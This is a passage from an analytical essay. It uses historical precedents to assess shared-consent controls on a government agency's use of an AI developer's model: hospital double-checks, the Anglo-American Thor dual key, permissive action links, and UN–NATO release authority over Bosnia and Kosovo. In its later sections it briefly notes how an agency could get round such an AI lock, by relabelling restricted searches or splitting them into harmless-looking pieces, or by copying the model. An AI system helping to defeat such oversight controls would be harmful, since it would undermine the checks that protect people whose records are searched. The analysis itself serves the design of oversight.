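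If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, pairs would have caught about 89 percent of errors, so the second check delivered roughly half of its theoretical benefit. The shortfall is consistent with a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses. Some errors are presumably hard for everyone to spot, but part of the shortfall comes from the shirking that Sagan described, which psychologists call social loafing. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. They gained nothing measurable from the second check, whereas experienced nurses' detection rate rose from 63.2 to 82.5 percent.

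A second check can help and still miss most mistakes. In a smaller simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two checkers improved detection, but only 7 of 21 double-checking pairs spotted one of the planted errors, against 2 of 22 in the single-check group.

Double-checks seem to work less well in emergencies. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors that a double-check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. A bedside double-check in a paediatric emergency is perhaps the closest hospital equivalent to a two-hour deadline at night, although two hours leaves far more time to think.

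### Habit and volume

Hospital nurses may have to find a colleague to double-check every dose of certain drugs. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip or weaken the check when they are busy or interrupted, when no second nurse is free, or when the risk seems low. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A record that two people signed does not show any of this. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of opioid safety, the median staff member performed only one item of a seven-item double-check.

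Dropping a double-check requirement may do little harm where the checks have become routine. Westbrook cites a study of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. The study covered 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors or deaths. But such a study could miss a change in very rare, serious mistakes, which are the kind that a second approval for surveillance is meant to prevent.

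Nurses do seem to benefit from second checks they choose. In the Australian hospital, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower when nurses asked for a check that the rules did not require. They may have asked about the doses they were unsure of, although nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in general. An agency could take the same approach to honest mistakes by letting its analysts decide when to consult the developer. This would not prevent abuse, because an official who was improperly looking up a journalist would not ask for a check.

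A duty officer might also rely on an AI model to summarise or assess a request. That adds a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The nurses were checking people rather than a model, so their error rates can't be applied to someone approving a model's recommendations. But the trouble with primed checks gives some reason to doubt that a written explanation would help if it arrived with the recommendation, because the reader would already know what they were expected to find.

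### Putting an officer on the developer's phone

The hospital evidence supports using an experienced officer who handles few requests and reaches a provisional decision before hearing the agency's conclusion. Horten's result also gives some support for writing that decision down before any conversation with the agency. The extra time need not be a problem, since independent checking took the nurses about five minutes longer per set of medicines, and even several times that would fit within two hours.

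The officer has a much harder time checking independently than a nurse does. Two nurses can look at the same chart and syringe, but the officer depends on the agency's briefing, so the officer's check is always partly primed by it. Secrecy makes this worse because the officer may be unable to ask a colleague or look anything up.

The two approvers in most of these experiments also had the same goal, whether that was a bribe or a patient's safety. A developer and an agency are often at odds, and nobody has tested how that affects a second check. Rivalry might make the officer more alert than a friendly colleague would be, but it might equally lead the officer to refuse a search for reasons unrelated to its merits. The nursing trials don't show how often that would happen, because they measured missed errors and time, not how often a checker wrongly stopped a correct dose.

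Westbrook and colleagues knew how many errors the nurses missed because the researchers had planted them. A developer could use the same method, mixing fake improper requests in with the real ones and counting how many its officers approve. That count would be far more informative than an overall approval rate. The fakes might also keep officers alert, since they would expect an improper request now and then. The agency would have to help write the fakes, because only its staff know what a real request looks like, and it would have to keep those staff from tipping off the officers.

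## Dual keys on nuclear weapons

The United States supplied Thor missiles to Britain between 1959 and 1963. Each government held a metal key, and a nuclear launch required both. Thor resembles an AI model that a developer supplies to a government, because one party built the weapon and the other ran it on its own bases. But the United States was a superpower dealing with an ally that needed it, whereas an AI developer deals with a government that can change the laws the developer has to obey.

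### Sixty missiles in eastern England

The Thor missile carried a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but its range of 1,500 miles was too short to reach the Soviet Union from American soil. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed in principle in March 1957 to base it in Britain. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite that October, the US government wanted to move quickly, which gave Britain more bargaining power in the negotiations.

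*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), a history based on British and American archives, traces the two keys to a draft agreement of January 1958. The Labour opposition and anti-nuclear campaigners were attacking the government over American nuclear operations in Britain. An American diplomat had reported that London wanted a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control", which suggests that ministers wanted the key partly to satisfy Parliament. The final agreement, signed on 22 February 1958, made a launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments", taking into account the circumstances and NATO's mutual defence promise.

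By April 1960 the Royal Air Force (RAF) had 60 Thor missiles at 20 sites. British crews operated them, and American officers had custody of the warheads. A launch order had to come through two channels, from the Air Ministry through RAF Bomber Command and from the US Strategic Air Command through its division in Britain. The crew needed about 15 minutes to check the equipment, roll back the shelter, raise the missile and fuel it. In the last phase, an officer from each country turned a key after authenticated codes had arrived. The British key started the missile and the American key armed the warhead.

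### From 57 hours to 15 minutes

The original plan would have given the Americans much stronger control than a key provides, because they would have stored the warheads centrally and brought them out only when a crisis developed. Officials estimated that the missiles would take 57 hours to make ready if the warheads were at Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk, 24 hours if they were at the four main Thor bases, and 15 minutes if they were already on the missiles.

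The two governments' decision in May 1960 to keep the warheads on the missiles cut the time from 57 hours to 15 minutes. Popular accounts often credit the dual key, but this does not fit the dates Twigge and Scott give, since the two keys were already in the draft of January 1958. The dual key made the change easier to accept, because it left the Americans with some control once the warheads had left the store.

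The main reason for the change was a British intelligence estimate that the government would have only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. A missile that took 24 hours or more to prepare would then be "largely valueless", according to one official paper. An American senator, Stuart Symington, also threatened to complain to Congress about the slow response. But officials worried that lightning might set off a warhead, and although they considered the risk remote, it delayed the decision.

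Fitting the warheads weakened American control, as Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told the secretary of state in May 1960. US law required the country to keep possession of its nuclear weapons. Anderson argued that if holding one of two firing keys counted as exclusive custody, the ally with the other key could claim exclusive custody too. According to the Pentagon's internal history of nuclear custody, posted online by the Nautilus Institute (2015), the Defense Department accepted that the two keys gave joint control of the missile, but maintained that the American officer's control over the launch amounted to full possession of the warhead. This reply is not very convincing, because a key only lets its holder prevent a launch, while somebody who possesses a warhead can also take it away, and these warheads sat on British-operated missiles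 at British bases.

The lock had faults. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then fixed the fault on all the missiles. Another launch officer told Twigge and Scott that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses rather than exploit them. The historians think a British crew could possibly have armed a missile without American consent, but find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have launched one without the British. Only one American took part in each launch, surrounded by a British crew on a British base. A developer's employee who holds a key inside a government building would be in a similar position.

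### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis strained this arrangement because, for several days, the two officers needed to launch a Thor belonged to forces at different levels of alert. Strategic Air Command moved to DEFCON 3, a heightened state of alert, on 22 October 1962 and to DEFCON 2, one step below the highest alert, on 24 October. Bomber Command did not declare its own Alert Condition 3, roughly equivalent to DEFCON 3, until 1 p.m. on 27 October.

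Normally about 39 of the missiles were ready to launch within 15 minutes. During the crisis, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, raised the number to 59 by telephone, leaving out one that the RAF used for training. According to Twigge and Scott, he apparently didn't consult the American authorities. The American division in Britain must have known, since its officers were at the sites, but the political scientist Scott Sagan found no sign that senior officials in Washington knew.

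The British were not entirely clear about it either. Macmillan told the head of the RAF on the morning of 27 October that he did not want Bomber Command alerted but wanted it to be able to act if necessary. Cross had the authority to declare Alert Condition 3 without asking a minister, and Twigge and Scott find no evidence that he exceeded his powers. Scott, in *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, is more cautious about what the prime minister understood, and cites evidence that crews raised some missiles upright, which left them eight minutes from launch. Soviet observers might have taken this for preparation to attack.

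Nobody tried to launch a Thor during the crisis, so it did not test whether an officer would have withheld a key. It did show that the keys covered little of the process, because one commander could bring almost the whole force close to launching without the other government's consent, even though each government could veto the launch itself. Similarly, an agency that needed a developer's consent to run a search could collect the records, load them into the system and write the query before asking. The developer would then have to decide under time pressure, with everything else ready.

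Accounts of who spoke to whom during the crisis conflict. Cross recalled that he could not get an answer from the Air Ministry or Strategic Air Command throughout, while his senior staff officer, Stewart Menaul, wrote that Cross was in continuous contact with both. Woolven's *Selected Chronology of the RAF and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* compares the official files with the memories of those involved. Menaul remembered Cross raising the alert at about two in the morning as part of an exercise, but the files put the alert at one in the afternoon and contain no record of the exercise. Given these discrepancies, a developer and an agency would be unwise to rely on memory to establish what was said in a telephone call.

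On 26 October Macmillan suggested to President Kennedy that Britain might immobilise the Thors under United Nations supervision, to help the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, save face. Kennedy did not want to bring missiles in Europe into the bargaining, at least openly, and Macmillan did not go ahead. Although the exchange was friendly, it shows that a keyholder can use its share of control for purposes unrelated to whether a particular launch is justified.

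### American custody elsewhere in NATO

Besides Thor missiles, the United States supplied 30 Jupiter missiles to Italy and 15 to Turkey, and nuclear bombs, shells and short-range rockets to several allied forces. Under Project E, a 1957 arrangement, it stored bombs for British aircraft at RAF airfields and kept custody of them until the president released them.

The Pentagon required that nobody be able to obtain a weapon without authorisation except by "an act of force". The Nautilus Institute document describes how American custodians applied this rule to different weapons around 1960. Where there was time, they kept back a part the weapon needed to work.

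| Weapon | What the Americans held until release | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Honest John and Corporal ground-launched missiles | The nuclear capsule or arming plug, with the warhead normally in storage | Hours of warning expected |
| Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile | The arming plug, the motor igniters and control of the firing console | Some missiles always on launchers |
| Allied aircraft on alert | The weapon on the aircraft, under an American custodian | 15 minutes |
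| Thor and Jupiter | No removable part, only the custodian's role in the launch | 15 minutes at high readiness |

The faster a weapon had to be ready for use, the less the Americans could withhold from the ally. An arming plug in an American safe was a strong key because the ally could not use the weapon without it, but a custodian standing beside an armed aircraft was a much weaker one. Representative Chet Holifield, a senior member of the congressional committee, was willing to accept that a guarded aircraft on the ground was still in American custody, but he saw no way to claim this once it had taken off.

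In late 1960 Holifield and other members of Congress inspected 15 nuclear installations in eight countries. According to a State Department summary of their report, held by the National Security Archive, they called the custody system fictional, considered a Jupiter missile site in Italy vulnerable to sabotage and opposed building the planned sites in Turkey. Holifield later told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that custody had in practice passed to the allies, leaving "just a token custody on our part". One base depended on commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

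The inspectors were not neutral. According to the State Department's summary, they found "what many of them hoped to find", and the committee had been arguing with the executive over custody for most of that year. By September 1962, according to Holifield himself, a further inspection had found that security had greatly improved. But the weakness was real enough that both the outgoing and incoming administrations had to answer for it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that it was partly deliberate, because Eisenhower wanted the European allies to have effective control of nuclear weapons and did not mind if legal custody was weak.

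Holifield's main complaint was about honesty. He said that if the government wanted joint possession, it should ask Congress to change the law instead of developing an "illegal fiction". One could make the same complaint about a usage policy that a developer cannot enforce, since the public may believe that somebody is checking compliance.

Project E restricted how Britain could use a large part of its bomber force. The RAF stopped relying on it for strategic bombers in 1962, once Britain had enough powerful bombs of its own, but Britain kept using American weapons in other roles for decades. A government that dislikes a supplier holding a key has an incentive to build its own version of the technology, and it can do so most easily for the uses it cares about most.

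### The permissive action link

During the 1960 inspection, Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands. It would protect the weapons even if someone seized them in what Holifield called "a Colonel's Revolt". The idea became the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code.

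Kennedy ordered the locks in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), dated 6 June. Attached was advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who distinguished four aims, each harder to achieve than the last:

1. stopping a single deranged person;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
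4. making the weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing precautions had partly achieved the first aim and that the new locks would deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. The locks could not fully achieve the last aim, which would need a mechanism to destroy the weapon if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

For aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles, the proposed lock was an electromechanical device that needed a preset number before the weapon would work. Some bombs could not easily take one, so as a stopgap technicians would put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. For these bombs and for short-range weapons, custodians would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, later practice required two different codes, entered together or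 close together, so that no one person could arm a weapon. A page at Columbia University quotes a weapons designer's view that a permissive action link (PAL) should be extremely hard to bypass.

The lock meant that having a weapon was no longer enough to use it. Before the lock, an ally's troops could overpower the American custodian and take the plug or the key. Now, if the code was at a distant headquarters, they could capture both the weapon and the custodian and still be unable to arm the weapon. According to Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the history of the locks, the original motive was control over allies. The allied government still had a veto over weapons that its forces carried, because it commanded the pilots and missile crews.

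The lock's effect depended on who held the code. Wiesner pointed out that commanders could keep it at any level and, in an emergency, release it to the American custodian in the field, restoring the earlier levels of readiness and control. A code kept beside the weapon would help against a lone intruder but do little against a revolt, while one kept far away might not arrive in time. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that American forces could be "disarmed in effect" if an explosion destroyed the headquarters with the codes. The PAL did not resolve this problem, which is Feaver's always/never dilemma, but it let commanders choose the balance between readiness and control and change it later without moving any warheads.

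Wiesner had offered Kennedy five options. The narrowest covered the Jupiters and the allied aircraft on alert and would have taken until June 1963. Kennedy chose the broadest, which included weapons in American hands and would take until August 1964. Holifield's committee thought this went too far and questioned the $23.3 million programme, because weapons on American ships did not need protection from allies. Some officials wanted to treat every NATO member alike, and locking everyone's weapons would presumably offend the Italians and the Turks less than locking only theirs. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work priority over nearly everything else. The Thors never received the locks because Britain was already withdrawing the missiles.

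### Britain's promise without a key

Twenty years later, the British and American positions were reversed. NATO had decided in 1979 to place American cruise missiles in Western Europe, including 160 at two British bases, Greenham Common and Molesworth. This time the United States would own the missiles and supply the crews, and the British would have no key. This arrangement became a major political issue in 1983, with the first missiles due that autumn.

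Margaret Thatcher's government relied on an understanding about American bases in Britain that dated from 1951 and that Winston Churchill and President Truman confirmed publicly in January 1952. Under it, using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments, "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". The wording covers any emergency use of the bases, including conventional bombing raids. A secret 1958 agreement added that the president and the prime minister would speak to each other personally before a nuclear attack from British soil. In May 1983 Thatcher told Parliament that the understanding meant no nuclear weapon would be fired or launched from British territory without the prime minister's agreement.

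Thatcher's version is much clearer than the 1952 text, which does not mention a veto or specify what happens if the two leaders disagree. "Joint decision" would ordinarily mean that both must agree, and two American administrations had accepted similar words for Thor, where Britain plainly could refuse. But a president with minutes to respond to an attack could cite "the circumstances prevailing at the time" as a reason not to wait. The same ambiguity mattered less with Thor, because the missile would not start without the British key.

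Supporters of a physical key, including David Owen of the Social Democratic Party and some Conservatives, wanted the protection Britain had had with Thor. A lock would work even if the phone lines failed or a president interpreted the understanding differently. It would also let the public see that the government had control, without having to trust a secret procedure.

Ministers replied that the understanding had covered American nuclear forces in Britain for three decades and that successive governments had been satisfied with it. Demanding a key for one weapon would suggest that the promise was inadequate for all the others. Britain could have had a dual key if it had bought the missiles and provided crews, but the government did not want to commit the money or manpower. A second key might also have weakened deterrence by encouraging the Soviet Union to hope that the allies would fail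 to agree under pressure. West Germany, which was taking American missiles too, did not want a key because German control over the use of nuclear weapons was highly controversial at home and abroad.

The Cuban crisis offers some evidence of how far Britain could rely on such a promise. Kennedy assured Macmillan that he would telephone before doing anything drastic. Twigge and Scott report that Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, advised that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted". The comparison is loose, because Kennedy was promising to talk about an attack on Cuba, not a launch from Britain. But Caccia evidently expected the Americans to make up their minds before informing his government.

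In October 1983 the United States invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, over Thatcher's objections. This gave supporters of a dual key a new example, but the British government did not change its position, and the first cruise missiles arrived three weeks later. They were removed by 1991 under a disarmament treaty, and no crisis ever tested the promise.

The British government had reason to trust this promise. The United States had a great deal to lose by breaking it, because it depended on Britain for bases, intelligence and political support, and expected to for decades. But like any promise written for emergencies, it was weakest during an emergency, when a president might believe that waiting meant losing a nuclear war. A developer that relies on a contract clause has less bargaining power than Britain had.

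### Locks on missiles and on software

Both governments could count the 60 missiles, and each had officers at every site. When one officer found that leaning on a panel could arm a warhead, engineers could inspect the other missiles and fix them. An AI model is a file that someone can copy without removing the original, so a developer that inspected a government computer and found the lock intact would still not know whether an unlocked copy was running elsewhere. Copying the file may also take only the right password, whereas stealing a warhead took an act of force, as the Pentagon's rule required.

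A nuclear launch is also unmistakable, whereas the agency and the developer could disagree about whether the night-time search is restricted. The agency could avoid an AI lock by describing a restricted search as an ordinary one, or by splitting it into smaller searches that each look harmless.

Nuclear keyholders expected to make at most one decision in their careers. Crews could rehearse it repeatedly, and two governments could station an officer at each site for years. An agency, however, may use an AI model thousands of times a day. If each use needed two people's approval, they would soon be approving requests out of habit, as the nurses did with their double-checks. The nuclear precedent therefore suits a few clearly defined uses, such as switching on a capability that the developer normally keeps disabled, much better than it suits everyday queries.

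The PAL is the most promising of these precedents for a developer, because it gave a supplier control over equipment already in someone else's hands. A digital version would have to work on a machine that the government owns and can take apart. The United States also had leverage that no company has. If an ally had broken a lock, the United States could have stopped supplying weapons, withdrawn its troops or left the ally to face the Soviet Union alone. A developer whose own government broke the lock could stop sending updates and sue in that same state's courts.

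## Shared release authority in coalitions

From 1993 to 1995, NATO aircraft could bomb ground targets in Bosnia only if the United Nations and NATO both agreed. Officials called this arrangement "dual key", a term borrowed from nuclear weapons, although no lock or code physically prevented a pilot from dropping a bomb. The two organisations shared release authority, the power in a coalition to approve a weapon's use or a strike on a given target. No Thor missile was ever fired in war, but UN and NATO officials in Bosnia handled requests from soldiers under fire, so their refusals can be traced. One important difference from AI is that a government can pass laws that bind a developer, while neither the UN nor NATO could pass laws that bound the other.

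### Who held the keys in Bosnia

In 1993, a year into the war in Bosnia, the UN Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other places "safe areas" and gave its peacekeepers a mandate to deter attacks on them. The peacekeepers were lightly armed and had too few troops, so their only serious threat against the Bosnian Serb army was NATO aircraft. The United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) gives the fullest official account of what followed. Secretary-General Kofi Annan, who wrote it, had run UN peacekeeping during much of the period and counts himself among those who made mistakes.

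On 9 August 1993, NATO's council of ambassadors approved the dual-key arrangement for air strikes. UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali had to authorise the first use of air power. Each strike then needed the agreement of both the UN's Force Commander for the former Yugoslavia and the admiral in charge of NATO's southern command. According to The Independent's *Bosnia*, a dispatch from Brussels that week, Boutros-Ghali's role was stronger than the United States had expected, and the approval process looked so complicated that it raised doubts about whether NATO would ever act.

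Under the rules, close air support meant attacking forces that were attacking UN personnel, while air strikes could hit targets far from the fighting, such as ammunition stores, for a wider military or political purpose. *Responsibility of Command* (Bucknam 2003), a study based on interviews with many of the commanders, describes how Boutros-Ghali delegated the power to approve close air support but not the power to approve air strikes. By mid-February 1994, his civilian representative in the region, Yasushi Akashi, could approve close air support anywhere in Bosnia.

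A request for close air support started with the battalion commander in the threatened town. By 1995 it then went to a regional headquarters, which for Srebrenica was in Tuzla, then to the UN command for Bosnia in Sarajevo, and then to Zagreb in Croatia, where the Force Commander advised Akashi, who decided. NATO's commander also had to approve. If five independent approvers each wrongly refused 5 percent of proper requests, the rate used in the earlier calculations, together they would block about 23 percent of them.

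The peacekeepers first requested air support on 12 March 1994, when a Serb tank was firing near French troops at Bihać. The approvals took so long that no aircraft attacked. A month later, at Goražde, the UN and NATO both approved air attacks. American aircraft destroyed a Serb command post on 10 April, and the bombardment of the town stopped. It resumed the next day, and a second air attack stopped it again. Serb forces then took about 150 UN personnel hostage. On 16 April they shot down a NATO aircraft whose pilot had made several passes over a tank because the UN wanted confirmation that the tank was attacking.

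After that, the NATO commander said he would no longer approve attacks on small battlefield targets, only on strategic ones. The UN commander in Bosnia, General Sir Michael Rose, thought almost the opposite. "Hitting one tank is peacekeeping," he said later that year, whereas hitting infrastructure and command posts was war. Besides the obvious risk of delay, shared control carries the risk that two keyholders would each approve many requests but hardly any of the same ones.

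The threat of bombing sometimes worked, as in February 1994, when it helped persuade both sides to withdraw many of their heavy weapons from around Sarajevo. But in May 1995, after NATO bombed ammunition bunkers near Pale, the Bosnian Serbs' headquarters, the Serbs shelled Tuzla, killing 71 people, and left more than 400 UN personnel either hostage or unable to move. The UN, one of the two keyholders, had thousands of people on the ground whom the Serbs could seize in response to bombing. Akashi told Rose's successor as UN commander in Bosnia that the safety of UN personnel would, for the time being, come before carrying out the mandate.

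### Six days at Srebrenica

About 450 Dutch peacekeepers were in Srebrenica when the Bosnian Serb army attacked on 6 July 1995. The table traces their requests for air support, as the United Nations reconstructed them from field reports and interviews.

| Date | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July, early afternoon | The Dutch commander telephones after a tank fires directly at an observation post | Tuzla approves; Sarajevo discourages the request |
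| 8 July, early afternoon | The Dutch commander asks again after more fire hits the same post | Sarajevo discourages the request and prefers to withdraw the crew |
| 9 July, evening | Sarajevo sends Zagreb a written request with a list of targets | Zagreb keeps it as a standing request and warns the Serbs |
| 10 July, evening | The Dutch commander asks as Serb infantry appear above the town | Tuzla and Sarajevo approve; the Force Commander decides to wait for morning |
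| 11 July, from about 7:45 a.m. | The Dutch ask again, probably twice | Zagreb receives the request at about 11 a.m.; Akashi approves it at 12:17 p.m. |

The chief of staff in Sarajevo, a Dutch general, refused the first two requests even though he did not hold a key. He discouraged them because he understood the Force Commander to want air power only as a last resort. According to the United Nations, staff officers in Zagreb apparently agreed with him, but neither Akashi nor the Force Commander, General Bernard Janvier, had to make a decision. Both men spent 8 July at a meeting in Geneva where nobody mentioned the attack. When Akashi returned to Zagreb the next day, an aide confirmed that no request had arrived there, which was technically true because both had been stopped in Sarajevo.

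In Bucknam's account, by contrast, the Dutch officers discussed air support on 6 July and chose to do without it, and the first request came on the morning of 10 July. Both accounts could describe the same telephone call, since little trace remains when a superior talks someone out of a request. Shared consent for AI could have the same problem. If an agency's lawyers or a developer's account managers quietly discouraged requests, the official record would show that the keyholder hardly ever refused.

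Janvier's decision against air support on the evening of 10 July is easier to defend than his critics have acknowledged. Aircraft could have been ready within an hour. But by the time he had consulted his staff, the Dutch government and a Serb general who denied that his troops had fired on the Dutch, it was dark and the fighting had died down. Janvier feared hitting friendly troops. The Dutch commander in the town also thought air support would not be useful then, and asked for it to be ready at six the next morning.

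After a misunderstanding of the plan overnight, the Dutch expected NATO to bomb 40 targets at 6:50 a.m. and took shelter in their bunkers, while officers in Zagreb waited for the Dutch to report a new attack. When no bombs fell, the Dutch sent a request. The request may have been delayed for half an hour in Tuzla because it was incomplete or on the wrong form, or because the fax line was down. Meanwhile the NATO aircraft, which had been in the air since 6 a.m., went back to Italy to refuel. The Serbs resumed their attack at about 11 a.m., and Bucknam thinks they had learned from their air defence network that the planes were leaving.

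Akashi finally signed the form that Sarajevo had submitted on 9 July, so any argument that morning about paperwork did not affect his decision. Two aircraft dropped two bombs at about 2:40 p.m., when Serb soldiers were already in the town. They threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees. The Dutch defence minister telephoned Akashi to ask for a halt, and Akashi complied. Over the following days Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys from Srebrenica. In November 1999 the Red Cross still had tracing requests for 7,336 missing people.

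### A key in a general's hands

Ministers from 15 countries met in London on 21 July and, according to the British chairman's statement, warned that any attack on Goražde would meet a "substantial and decisive response". NATO's council wrote this into its rules on 25 July and extended them to Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihać a week later. The rules still required the UN and NATO commanders to agree, but they now described in advance the kinds of threat that would justify air strikes. Akashi worried that this made bombing almost automatic. Boutros-Ghali backed the new rules anyway and immediately transferred the UN's authority from Akashi to Janvier.

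On 28 August, shortly after 11 a.m., a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. Janvier was away on personal business, so the key had passed to General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia. Smith had spent two months moving peacekeepers out of places where Serb forces could capture them, but one unit was still crossing Serb-held territory. He hid his intentions from the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, so that Mladić would let the unit leave. At about 8 p.m. he turned the key without consulting his UN superiors or the governments that had supplied his troops. UN headquarters in New York learned of the decision six hours later.

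NATO started bombing at 3 a.m. on 30 August. Owen's *Operation Deliberate Force in Bosnia, 1995* counts 12 days of bombing up to 14 September, with about 300 flights on a typical day. The UN and NATO had reviewed the targets through a joint board, according to *Operation Deliberate Force*, an online history of the campaign. In effect, General Smith had consented to the campaign as a whole rather than to each strike. Akashi wrote to the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, that UN officials were "not in a position to stop those operations". That slightly overstated the UN's lack of control, since the strikes were to continue only until both commanders judged that the threat to Sarajevo had ended, but the UN did have much less chance to object after the first approval.

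### Whether the dual key was to blame

Admiral Leighton Smith, who held NATO's key in 1995, blamed the UN. RFE/RL reported in July 1996 that he had telephoned UN commanders over several days to ask for air strikes while Srebrenica was under attack, and that the UN had blocked them. *The UN and No-fly Zones* also describes the dual key as confusing and inadequate for a fast response, and the events of the morning of 11 July 1995 support that judgement.

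It is much less clear that NATO would have acted alone. Bucknam writes that American officials demanded air strikes within NATO on 9 July, but the Dutch, whose soldiers were already prisoners, overrode them. NATO takes decisions by consensus, so a reluctant ally could have blocked an attack even if the UN had held no key. Annan writes that he and his colleagues did not want to bomb because they feared that bombing would bring the UN into the war, that they could not stop it once it had begun, that it would disrupt aid, and that the Serbs would take revenge on peacekeepers. A faster procedure would not have removed any of these fears. In August, with two keys still required, both commanders agreed within nine hours.

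Political will may not fully explain the August decision, because a lot else had changed. Croatian forces had just inflicted a major defeat on Serb forces in Croatia, American diplomats were pushing for a settlement, and the UN had fewer exposed soldiers and a new force with heavy guns. In addition, the general who now held the UN key wanted to use it.

The procedure had made the reluctance worse in at least one way, because nobody senior had to take responsibility for refusing on 6 and 8 July. Serb documents suggest that the attackers at first had limited aims and decided to take the whole enclave only after advancing more easily than they expected. An air attack on the first day might have deterred them from going that far. Bucknam considers it unrealistic to think that air power could have defended Srebrenica, and he may be right about 11 July, but discouraging an army that has not yet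 decided how far to go is easier than stopping it at the edge of the town.

A developer and an agency could easily avoid part of this problem by sending every request directly to a named keyholder and recording any that staff withdraw. The UN's vulnerability would be harder to avoid. A developer would have to consider what the government might do to its contracts, much as the UN's keyholders had to consider what Serb forces might do to UN personnel. The developer's position is worse in one respect, because the threat would come from the other keyholder.

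### Target review over Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. This time the UN did not have to approve strikes, but the 19 allies had to agree among themselves. NATO's council approved broad phases of the campaign, and some governments then reviewed individual targets. According to Dana Priest's reporting in the Washington Post that September, the American, British and French leaders divided up the review of the most sensitive ones. Tony Blair wanted to approve any target for B-52 bombers flying from Britain, and Jacques Chirac wanted to review targets in Montenegro. All three wanted to see any target, such as the electricity grid, where an attack might kill or otherwise affect many civilians.

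French President Jacques Chirac refused to let NATO bomb bridges in Belgrade in 1999 and later took credit for the ones that survived. Human Rights Watch reported in 2000 that NATO had also planned to bomb the headquarters of Serbian state television on 12 April but postponed the attack because French officials questioned whether it was a lawful target. NATO bombed it on 23 April, killing 16 people. Allies approved routine targets much faster, but an eleven-day review would rule out shared consent for most uses of AI that an intelligence agency considers urgent.

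The United States avoided part of the shared process by running some missions itself. It planned B-2 and F-117 stealth flights and cruise missile attacks on a separate American schedule, partly to protect secret technology. Allied officers sometimes learned of these flights only when the aircraft appeared on their screens. The French defence ministry complained in a review that the United States had conducted some operations outside NATO's procedures, and the Pentagon acknowledged in its own review that the parallel command structures had complicated planning.

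One of the American missions hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing that the building belonged to a Yugoslav arms agency. Allied review might not have caught the mistake, because the allies would probably have received the same wrong location in the same briefing. The broader problem is that a partner with enough aircraft of its own can decide which missions the others get to review. An agency with several AI models could similarly decide which uses a developer gets to review.

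### The red card

Each ally also had a simpler power, which officers call the red card. A national representative sits in the coalition's air operations centre and can withdraw that country's forces from a mission that breaks its laws or policy. If a Dutch officer uses the red card, Dutch aircraft do not fly the mission, but the coalition can ask another country to bomb the target.

Coalitions have for decades used red cards, which let a country keep its own forces out of a mission, while vetoes over what other members do cause constant quarrels. A country already commands its own pilots, so it can refuse without relying on anyone's promise. A refusal also disrupts the coalition less if another member can take over the mission, so the refusing country has less leverage and the others have less reason to override it. Every government wants the same right for itself. Even the United States,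 which resented French objections to American targets, would be very unlikely to let an ally order American pilots to attack.

The drawback of a red card is that it often fails to stop the mission, because another member can carry it out. Sah and Stiglitz call an arrangement like this, in which any one member's approval is enough, a polyarchy. Suppose five allies could each fly a mission, and each would wrongly approve an improper one a tenth of the time. If they judge independently, at least one of them would approve it about 41 percent of the time. A developer that refuses to let an agency use its model for a particular search is also using a red card, and the agency may run the search on a competitor's model instead. The refusal would keep the developer out of the search, which may matter a great deal to its staff and customers, but it would not protect the people whose records the agency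 wanted.

A red card, a country's right to refuse a coalition strike, is of little use if the country cannot examine the target for itself. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, and the explosion killed dozens of civilians. A Dutch officer had been in a position to refuse the strike, but the Dutch could not check the target independently. A Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in January 2025 that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on its American partners' information.

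A country that refuses to let its bases be used for a strike can also stop an ally from carrying it out. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded NATO's air operations over Kosovo, complained in a speech in 2000 that national representatives had sometimes objected when aircraft were already on their way. Some said their parliament would not let their own aircraft hit the target, while others said an American aircraft could not hit the target because the plane had taken off from their soil.

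### Missiles in somebody else's hands

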